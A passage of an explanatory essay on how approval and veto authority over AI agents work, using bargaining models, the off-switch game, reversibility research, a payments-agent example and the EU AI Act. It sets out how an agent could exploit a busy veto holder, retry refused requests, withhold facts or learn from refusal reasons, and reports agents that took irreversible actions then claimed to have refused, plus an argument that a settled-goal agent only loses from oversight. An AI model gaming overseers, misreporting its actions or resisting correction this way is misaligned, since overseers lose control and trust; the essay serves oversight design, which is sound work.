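| **3** | Nothing | Stays at 3 | Stays at 7 |

The agent can get larger changes approved when the status quo is worse. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department can win approval for a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in poor condition. Similarly, an agent repairing a website that is down could get a much larger rewrite approved than one fixing a spelling mistake. Training that rewards finished tasks might be enough to make the agent ask for as much as usually gets approved, even if it isn't scheming.

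If the overseer always answers, the agent has this advantage under both approval and veto authority, because a refusal leaves the files at −4 in both cases. The two differ when the overseer may not look. Under approval authority, silence also leaves the files at −4, so a request for 10 never succeeds and the agent still does best by asking for 4. Under veto authority, a request for 10 succeeds whenever the overseer doesn't look. If that happens with probability s, the agent ends up an average distance of 14(1 − s) from its ideal if it asks for 10, compared with 6 if it asks for 4. Asking for 10 is therefore better for the agent when s exceeds 57%.

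With the status quo at −1, the threshold is only 18%, because the agent would gain so little from the modest request. So a veto holder that examines 80% of requests would deter the excessive request in the first case but not in the second. This assumes that the agent has one attempt and faces no penalty for a refusal.

An overseer that could amend the request to 0 would remove the agent's advantage, but it would have to know enough to write the amendment. It could instead ask for several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyses a proposer that doesn't know which proposals the other side would veto. Such a proposer may do best to offer a menu, and the veto holder then often gets its first choice. An agent might offer to delete only the local old branches, only those whose work is already in the main version, or all of them. An agent that knows exactly what will pass has no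 such reason to offer a choice, so a designer would have to require it to.

Committees that decide by majority have another weakness if the agent can keep proposing changes. Suppose three overseers and an agent divide 12 hours of computer time, and any two overseers can approve a new division.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C | Agent | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
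| **First proposal** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B |
| **Second proposal** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | A and C |
| **Third proposal** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | B and C |

Each proposal benefits a majority, but together they leave all three overseers worse off than at the start. These overseers are short-sighted, but foresight wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, proved that in a broad class of such problems, a proposer facing sophisticated voters gets its favourite outcome whatever the starting point. A single overseer that judged correctly would reject any change that left it worse off, and so would a committee that required unanimity.

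### Formal and real authority

Overseers often depend on the agent for information as well as for proposals. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed boss picks their own favourite, while an uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

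Suppose an overseer has time to investigate 20% of decisions properly and the agent understands 90% of all decisions. The overseer then decides 20% of the time and the agent 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act. If a heavier workload reduces the overseer's share to 10%, the agent's rises to 81%, although the overseer's official role hasn't changed. Urgency has a similar effect, since the boss in the model investigates less when a project will soon lose its value.

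In this model, the boss can sensibly accept a proposal without examining it as long as the boss and the subordinate want broadly similar things. Aghion and Tirole find that having a somewhat overloaded boss can help a firm, because subordinates investigate more when they expect to get their way. That benefit probably matters less for AI agents, whose effort depends mainly on their training and settings.

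Aghion and Tirole also compare prior approval with an arrangement in which the subordinate starts work and the boss can stop it later at a cost. Suppose stopping costs 5, and the boss's preferred project is worth either 2 or 10 more than the one under way. The boss will tolerate the loss of 2 but step in to avoid the loss of 10. An overseer with approval authority could prevent both losses before work began. An agent whose overseer can only step in after work starts may therefore get away with small departures from what the overseer wants, even if the overseer notices every one.

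A drawback of approval authority is that a subordinate may withhold information that would help the boss overrule them. If the boss stays uninformed, the subordinate gets the full benefit of their favourite project with probability e. If the boss becomes informed, the subordinate gets a share β of that benefit. The subordinate therefore gains from informing the boss only if β is greater than e. With e at 90% and β at 50%, they would keep quiet, but they would speak up if their interests matched the boss's closely enough to raise β above 90%. This is a reason for an AI overseer to collect important facts with separate software, as Claude Code does in a few cases, instead of relying on the agent to volunteer them.

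### Delegation against a veto

Economists have also asked whether a boss should keep a veto. They usually use "veto" to mean approval authority. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) gives the example of an employee who must get approval before making an investment.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto typically leaves a boss worse off than full delegation, unless the boss's and subordinate's interests conflict severely. A subordinate who expects refusals may shape proposals to avoid them, so the boss learns less from each one. Marino reached the opposite conclusion in a different model, where a veto is better however far their preferences diverge, provided that it makes the subordinate drop poor projects and that such projects are common enough. For AI agents, the choice then depends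 on how many bad actions an agent would stop proposing because it predicted a refusal. An agent that misreads an instruction would still propose the bad action, since it hasn't detected the error.

In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2004) shows that the effect of a veto depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the right setting for a machine is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the agent knows the right setting, and it always prefers one that is 0.1 too high. The overseer arranges for any refusal to set the machine to 0.9. If the right setting is 0.3, the agent proposes 0.4. The overseer can work out that 0.3 would be better, but it accepts because a refusal would give 0.9. It refuses any proposal above 0.9. The overseer thus uses the agent's knowledge while limiting how high the agent can set the machine, and the average squared error is about 13% lower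 than if the agent chose freely.

Mylovanov proves that, under fairly general conditions, a veto with a well-chosen fallback can match any feasible arrangement. The fallback is what happens after a refusal, which is separate from what happens if the veto holder doesn't respond. Mylovanov therefore treats Parliament's affirmative and negative procedures as two examples of the same thing. When a reviewer refuses a coding agent's command, the usual fallback is that nothing happens, but designers could sometimes choose a better one. For example, if the reviewer refuses to let the agent delete branches, the software might archive them instead.

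An overseer can get honest advice from an agent that always wants the bigger change. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2025) describes an adviser who knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy suits the circumstances. Each is equally likely to be suitable. The policy maker gains 1 from a suitable policy and loses 3 from an unsuitable one. The adviser gains 1 from the mild policy and 2 from the aggressive one, whether or not it is suitable. Both get 0 if the policy maker does nothing. If the policy maker always approves the mild policy but approves the aggressive one only half the time, the adviser expects 1 from recommending either and has no reason to lie. The policy maker then averages 0.75, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

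The scheme requires the policy maker to reject half of the aggressive proposals, even though all of them are good when the adviser is honest. A reviewer that judged each request on its merits would approve them all, and the adviser would then propose the aggressive policy every time.

### Asking again

Hu and Lei's scheme also fails if the adviser can ask twice. The aggressive policy then gets through 75% of the time and is worth 1.5 to the adviser, so the adviser will always propose it. The policy maker's average payoff falls from 0.75 to −0.75.

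Retries weaken ordinary reviewers too. If a reviewer misses a share m of harmful requests, and each attempt gets an independent judgement, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m at 10%, three attempts give a miss rate of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, the same as for a committee of three in which any one member can approve. If the overseer examines only 80% of requests, its type of authority also makes a large difference. The table assumes that under approval authority, an unexamined request waits and uses up an attempt.

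| Attempts | Every request examined | Approval, 80% examined | Veto, 80% examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| **3** | 27.1% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| **7** | 52.2% | 44.2% | 90.0% |

Real judgements aren't independent. A reviewer that always gave the same answer to the same request would keep its miss rate at 10% no matter how often the agent asked. But a revised request gets a new judgement, and an honest agent has good reason to revise a request after a refusal.

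An overseer therefore needs to limit attempts and remember its refusals, so that it can recognise a new request for the same result. An overseer that misses 10% each time can allow only two independent attempts if its overall miss rate is to stay below 20%. To allow three attempts and still miss only 10% overall, it must miss no more than about 3.5% each time. Codex and Claude Code both act on repeated refusals, though in different ways.

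### Reasons for a refusal

Giving the agent a reason for a refusal helps it find an acceptable alternative. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, a reviewer that examined everything would stop about 100 harmless actions and 45 harmful ones. About two-thirds of its refusals would interrupt useful work, and many of the rest might stop honest mistakes that the agent could correct.

But any agent, honest or not, can also learn from a reason what the overseer will accept. Suppose the files are again at −4 and the agent favours 10, but it doesn't know whether the overseer's ideal is −1 or 1. An overseer at −1 would accept anything up to 2, and one at 1 would accept anything up to 6. If both are equally likely and the agent has one attempt, asking for 6 leaves the files an average of 9 steps from the agent's ideal, while asking for 2 leaves them 8 steps away, so it asks for 2. If the overseer's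 ideal is 1, the files end up one step from it instead of five. If the agent learned that this overseer would accept 6, it would ask for 6, and the overseer would gain nothing.

The harm from telling an agent the reason for a decision depends on the gap between what the overseer accepts and what it should accept. An agent that knows about a $100 refund limit can't misuse that knowledge if software keeps an accurate total. A model's judgement is less exact, so detailed feedback on how it scored a request could help an agent find the model's errors.

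The most useful reasons a reviewer can give often reveal little that an agent could exploit. If the reviewer says, "The user hasn't said whether shared branches count," an honest agent knows to ask the user. An agent with worse intentions learns only that it needs a permission it doesn't have, provided that the reviewer checks for that permission rather than taking the agent's word.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

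So far the agent has had goals of its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers an agent that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or reject it. The person knows what the action is worth to them.

Suppose deleting the old branches is worth 10 to the user if they meant it and −15 if they didn't, and the agent is 70% confident that they did. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks, a user who never errs allows the deletion only if they meant it, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The agent gains 4.5 by submitting to the user's decision, because it learns about its own goal from that decision.

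Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident or the overseer less reliable.

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking a perfect overseer | Asking is better if the overseer's error rate is below |
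|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| **95%** | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7% |
| **100%** | 10 | 10 | Never better |

The last column assumes that the overseer is equally likely to err on good and bad actions. An agent that is certain whether its action is good gains nothing by asking a perfect overseer, and loses by asking one that sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

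For an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the overseer allows an action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the overseer's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overseer overruled it at random. The agent should defer when Δ is positive.

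*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for an agent that estimates a person's wishes from what the person communicates. If the person is boundedly rational, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those wishes.

Designers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible about its goal, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the agent can learn about its goal only from the overseer. An agent with other sources might have less reason to defer. The incentive to defer also weakens when the overseer lacks facts the agent has, because the agent then considers the overseer more likely to err.

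The game assumes that the overseer always answers, but approval and veto authority have different effects when it sometimes doesn't. Suppose the overseer never errs but answers only 80% of requests in time. For the agent that is 95% confident, asking under approval authority is worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6, which is less than the 8.75 it expects from acting alone. Under a veto, it can go ahead when no answer comes, so telling the overseer is worth 7.6 + 0.2 × 8.75 = 9.35. A slow overseer can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a reason not to ask under approval authority, but not under a veto. However, an inattentive veto holder gives an agent with its own aims a reason to ask for too much.

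*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions in which asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so the agent determines which decisions are open to intervention. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, both sides learned to use oversight near the lava and skip it elsewhere, and the agent never entered the lava. The overseer didn't know the agent's destination and picked a safe move at random. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations when they trained two language models to play these roles in tasks with software tools.

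Under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting more independently provably can't make the person worse off by doing so. This result depends heavily on the designer setting the costs and penalties so that the two sides' incentives fit together in a particular way.

### When being overruled is only a cost

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it becomes more confident. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds deference into the agent's values. It specifies a small set of utility functions and proves that they are enough to make an agent accept correction in a one-round version of the off-switch game where the agent and the person observe different things.

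*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines an agent without either kind of protection. Its goal is settled, and it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything or correct its mistakes. Such an agent only loses by being overruled, even if its goal is harmless. If completing a project is worth 100 to the agent, a 5% chance that the overseer stops it at a loss of 80 lowers the expected value by 4. The agent would do better if the overseer were less likely to step in, whether the overseer has approval or veto authority.

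Clark concedes that this claim is "nearly analytic" once all its conditions hold, meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. It is debatable whether real AI agents have settled goals in this sense. Clark also accepts that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction."

An agent can be certain of its goal and still value oversight if it expects to make mistakes. Suppose it would ruin 10% of its projects, at a loss of 80 each, and the overseer would catch 90% of those mistakes. Oversight then prevents an average loss of 7.2 per project, more than the 4 lost to needless stops. If needless stops became twice as common, that loss would rise to 8, and the agent would be better off without the overseer. Needless stops can therefore weaken an agent's reason to accept oversight as well as slow its work.

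## Choosing the authority to fit the action

Stopping an agent needlessly wastes time and can weaken its reason to accept oversight, so designers try to save approval for the actions that most need it. They usually require approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions and rely on a veto for frequent ones that are easy to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fitting human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for the owner's fresh approval of external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the agent acts and then notifies the user.

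The rule gives no clear answer for actions that are both frequent and irreversible. A support agent may send 1,000 emails a day and be unable to recall any of them, but a person who had to approve every email would soon stop reading them. The rule also works only if designers know which actions are reversible, waiting is safe, and the stakes are apparent before review.

### What counts as reversible

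According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an action can be fully undone only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, whoever acted can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition, because people may have read it. Restoring a file can also do new damage. In the paper's tests, putting back a saved copy recovered the original text but erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

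Developers label many tools with terms such as "read-only" or "destructive", and software can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with their own ratings of 481 tools and found that the two differed for 118. If approval depended on the labels, 20 tools would run without approval that the ratings required, and 41 would need approval that the ratings didn't require. The ratings aren't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by accepting an AI system's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 of the other 73 moved towards "harder to undo".

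Even a reversible action does lasting harm if nobody notices the mistake in time. Let d be the chance that someone notices, u the cost of undoing the action, and L the loss if it stands. The expected loss from a harmful action is then

d × u + (1 − d) × L

If a mistake costs $20 to undo when someone notices it and $1,000 when nobody does, the expected loss per mistake is $69 if people notice 95% of mistakes and $510 if they notice half. A designer who relies on being able to undo actions therefore has to pay for someone to check them afterwards.

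Refusing every irreversible action is too blunt. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for steps that would undo an agent's proposed action and refuses the action if it can't find a good enough set. On simulated airline bookings, this raised the average task score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale. Across three kinds of customer service, however, scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task, and one model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the experiment doesn't establish why some of them fell. Some customers may have asked for something irreversible, in which case the agent needed an overseer who could approve it.

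### Dangerous delays and hidden stakes

Delaying an action can also have irreversible results. If an agent waits for permission to freeze a compromised bank account, the money may be gone before the answer comes. Designers should ask whether they could undo the result of waiting as well as the result of acting. The break-even rule accounts for the harm from delay, which a list of "irreversible actions" leaves out.

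Whatever sorts actions by their stakes has to examine them, so it is already an overseer and can make mistakes. A request to fetch a web page, for example, may carry private data out of the company even though it looks harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats outgoing requests as irreversible once the agent has read any data. In recordings of 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the software would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

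The agent is a poor choice to decide which type of authority each of its actions needs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused.

Some harms don't appear in any single action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages a research leader's mail and calendar. Each meeting it declines may seem unimportant, but after some weeks these refusals have cut a student off from supervision. An overseer who had to approve every step could miss this as easily as one with a veto.

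### Mixed designs

Most practical designs combine the two powers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks anything on a deny list, then allows anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. An AI reviewer can take the person's place. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous delete commands outright and leave other decisions to Claude Code's auto mode.

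A deny list blocks the actions on it even when the reviewer misjudges a request, and an allow list leaves the reviewer fewer requests to check. But whoever writes the lists can't know the details of each case, and the lists go out of date as tools change. Where the rules are kept also matters. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that software enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions. A later instruction can remove the second kind.

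A veto window keeps work moving when the overseer is busy, and a visible timer shows how much time is left. The new danger is that requests expire unread. If response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes, 37% of requests are still unanswered after ten minutes and 5% after thirty. These shares will be much higher at night or in an emergency.

People may also misunderstand what the timer does. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk et al., 2026) describes controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Operators can lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution", so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during a mission. But a "human-approved" action runs either when the operator approves it or when the timer expires. Because the action runs if the operator stays silent, the operator has only a veto. An operator who took the label literally might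 leave an escalatory action pending while dealing with something else, and the boat would carry it out when the timer expired. Two naval experts evaluated the design, which is still a concept.

A supervisor can make fewer decisions by approving a whole plan and then holding a veto over its steps. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that reviewing the plan won't reveal an error in the details of a later command. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the command's exact details, such as a payee and an amount, with the approved plan.

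When one step needs separate approval, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on that step. This reduces the delay that approval causes, but the software has to track which steps depend on which. If it misses a dependency, the agent may notify customers of a change that the overseer then refuses.

The overseer's authority can also change with conditions. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey wanted more automation under pressure, and the *Singapore Consensus* would relax approval for agents that prove reliable. But proving reliability takes a long time. After 3,000 actions without harm, we can be only about 95% confident that the harm rate is below one in 1,000. A record on one kind of task may also not apply to another, since a thousand correct refunds provide little evidence of how an agent handles large transfers.

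*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from the user which requests to approve automatically. A user who approves everything by habit would teach the software to stop asking. Switching modes also creates what van Tuijn and colleagues call mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about who is in control. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready made this mistake.

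An AI overseer can also escalate difficult requests to people, who may have information it lacks. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a system in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. But an overseer escalates only the requests it is unsure about. Auto mode's classifier, for example, might not escalate an action if it wrongly infers that the user has agreed to it.

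People can also receive more escalations than they can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when necessary. It also advises reserving some decisions for people, so they keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

### A payments agent

Suppose a payment company's agent makes 1,000 refunds a day of up to $100, makes ten transfers averaging $20,000, and sometimes closes accounts it suspects of fraud. One refund in 200 and one transfer in 200 is wrong. The company could divide authority like this:

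| Action | Overseer's authority | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Small refund** | AI reviewer has a veto | Refund runs, up to a total of $2,000 in unreviewed refunds |
| **Large transfer** | Person has approval authority | Transfer waits and a second person gets the request |
| **Freezing an account** | Person has approval authority after the freeze begins | Freeze ends after 24 hours |
| **Closing an account** | Person has approval authority | Account stays open |

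Letting refunds run when the reviewer is down is sensible, as long as ordinary software still enforces each customer's limit. The usual rule would require approval, because the company may never recover a mistaken refund. But if a wrong refund costs $40 on average and a needless delay costs $1, the ratio is 40, far below the break-even ratio of 199. A person who spent two minutes on each refund would need more than 33 hours a day to prevent at most $200 in losses. Once unreviewed refunds reach the $2,000 cap, the reviewer's veto becomes approval authority, which limits losses if someone exploits a long outage.

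For a large transfer, a mistake costs $20,000 and a delay perhaps $25. Because a mistake costs about 800 times as much, the company should hold large transfers until someone approves them. The approver needs to see the bank details on the transfer beside the payee's details on file, because a transfer for the correct amount can still go to the wrong account.

Payroll is an exception. If paying staff late costs $5,000, the ratio falls to 4, and under the rule the money should be sent even if nobody has reviewed the payment. A better solution is to get approval a day early and have software release the payment only if every name, account and amount still matches what was approved.

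Closing an account has two parts that need different treatment. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a thief controls an account holding $3,000, and that a thief would have a 50% chance of emptying it within an hour. Waiting an hour for approval would cost 0.6 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $900 on average. If an hour's freeze costs an honest customer $50, freezing the account immediately would cost 0.4 × $50 = $20 on average. The agent should therefore freeze the account immediately and ask for approval afterwards.

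The freeze lapses without approval, like one of Parliament's made-affirmative instruments. This protects an honest customer from a forgotten freeze, but it also gives a thief another chance if no one is on duty that day to approve the freeze. The company therefore needs someone on call at weekends. Closing the account can wait for a person's approval, since reopening it wouldn't undo a missed rent payment.

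### Who answers for the result

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe approval as a gate and a veto as a switch, because only the approver's contribution is necessary for the action to happen. Someone who approves a large transfer to the wrong account helps to cause the loss, whereas a wrong refund that a veto holder fails to stop would have happened even if the veto holder had not been there. This difference may seem to imply that an approver is an author of the result, while failing to veto is a lesser fault.

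Causation is a poor guide to fault here. An approver may have had one line of text and a few seconds to decide, while a veto holder had the full record and an hour to review it. Someone can be at fault for failing to prevent harm they didn't cause, as a lifeguard is for ignoring a drowning swimmer.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues instead base responsibility on a person's role. A driver, for example, has a duty to guard against collisions. They distinguish blame from answerability, which means having to explain and justify what happened. On their account, the research leader must answer for whether her instructions protected her students, even if she couldn't have foreseen any particular declined meeting. By the same reasoning, approvers and veto holders are answerable. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew, how long they had and whether they could have stopped the action. The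 Patriot officer was answerable for not aborting the missile, but the short time he had to act reduces his blame.

A company can abuse this kind of responsibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning from the legal scholar Fink that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. Approval authority makes this abuse easier, because the company can produce a record that the person said yes.

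An AI overseer can give reasons for its decisions, but it can't compensate anyone or lose its job, so the people who chose it, wrote its rules and set its default have to answer for its decisions. An engineer at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He still checks each command by hand when working on live systems.

Approval leaves a record of who decided and when, although this doesn't prove that the person read the request. An unused veto may leave no record, so a careful overseer who found no problem looks the same as one who never checked. A veto system therefore needs to record when each request reached the overseer, whether they opened it, what it showed them and when the time to veto it ran out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs, which cover data such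 as inputs, outputs and errors, don't show how people delegated work and exercised oversight.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that tidies software branches probably wouldn't qualify. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since Skitka's lesson about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

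*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. That is closer to a veto than to approval. Baum and Laux go further and argue that someone who must click "approve" for every decision is part of the process, and that clicking alone doesn't make them an overseer. An approver who examines requests and refuses bad ones can surely oversee, but would still need a way to interrupt work under way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the article assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can feasibly halt or reverse its actions. Bank transfers and sent emails, for example, often can't be reversed.

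For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act requires approval. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it, so no action follows if either doesn't respond. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Both may also be looking at the same blurred image, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

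None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

An AI overseer can't meet the EU AI Act's human oversight duty by itself, at least on the Act's plain wording. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. Two models also couldn't replace the two people who confirm a biometric match. But the Act lets organisations arrange their own resources, and *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, an opinion piece on a Commission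 forum, argues that people don't have to carry out every oversight activity themselves.

A model could therefore watch every action and alert a person who has the power to stop the system. That person must also be able to overrule the model and know how often it misses problems. Otherwise, relying on the absence of alerts would be a new case of the automation bias that the Act names.

The Act also requires organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to identify the people who verified each match. It does not require the log to record who declined to use a veto.

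### Who reviews the reviewer

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives no credit for human oversight unless someone has tested it with planted errors at a realistic workload. For claims with serious consequences, the framework doesn't accept overseers' measurements of their own performance. AI overseers should have to meet the same standard.

Random checks of approved actions won't find many misses. If the reviewer examines every action in the earlier example, an auditor can count the false alarms by looking at all 145 or so refusals. But only five of the 9,855 approved actions are harmful, so a random sample of 300 approvals has about a 14% chance of including any of them.

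Planted cases solve this problem because the auditor knows which ones are harmful. The auditor needs about 140 planted cases to estimate a catch rate of about 90% to within five percentage points. If planted cases are as rare as real ones, at one in 200, the test needs 28,000 requests. An AI reviewer could review these quickly, but a person who reviewed 100 requests a day would need 280 working days. Auditors of human overseers must therefore pool results from many people or plant cases more often, though planting them more often may make reviewers more alert than usual.

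Planted cases test only for the kinds of harm the auditor thought of. For the payments agent, these might include a changed bank account, a refund split between two customer names, and a forged request from a manager. The auditor should also switch the reviewer off during a test to confirm that refunds stop at the cap and transfers wait.

Someone also has to control the reviewer's rules. At Garner Health, another company that uses auto mode, teams learned to make the classifier's instructions more or less permissive. This helps them fit the reviewer to their work, but a team under pressure to finish could loosen its own supervision. The supervised agent should have no way to change the rules.

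A change that makes the reviewer stricter could take effect at once, subject to a veto, while one that makes it more lenient could wait for approval from someone outside the team. Even a stricter rule can do harm, for example by holding up payroll, so whoever has the veto must be available that day. The auditor can then rerun the planted cases under the new rules and compare the reviewer's verdicts with bank statements and customers' complaints, which neither the agent nor the reviewer controls.
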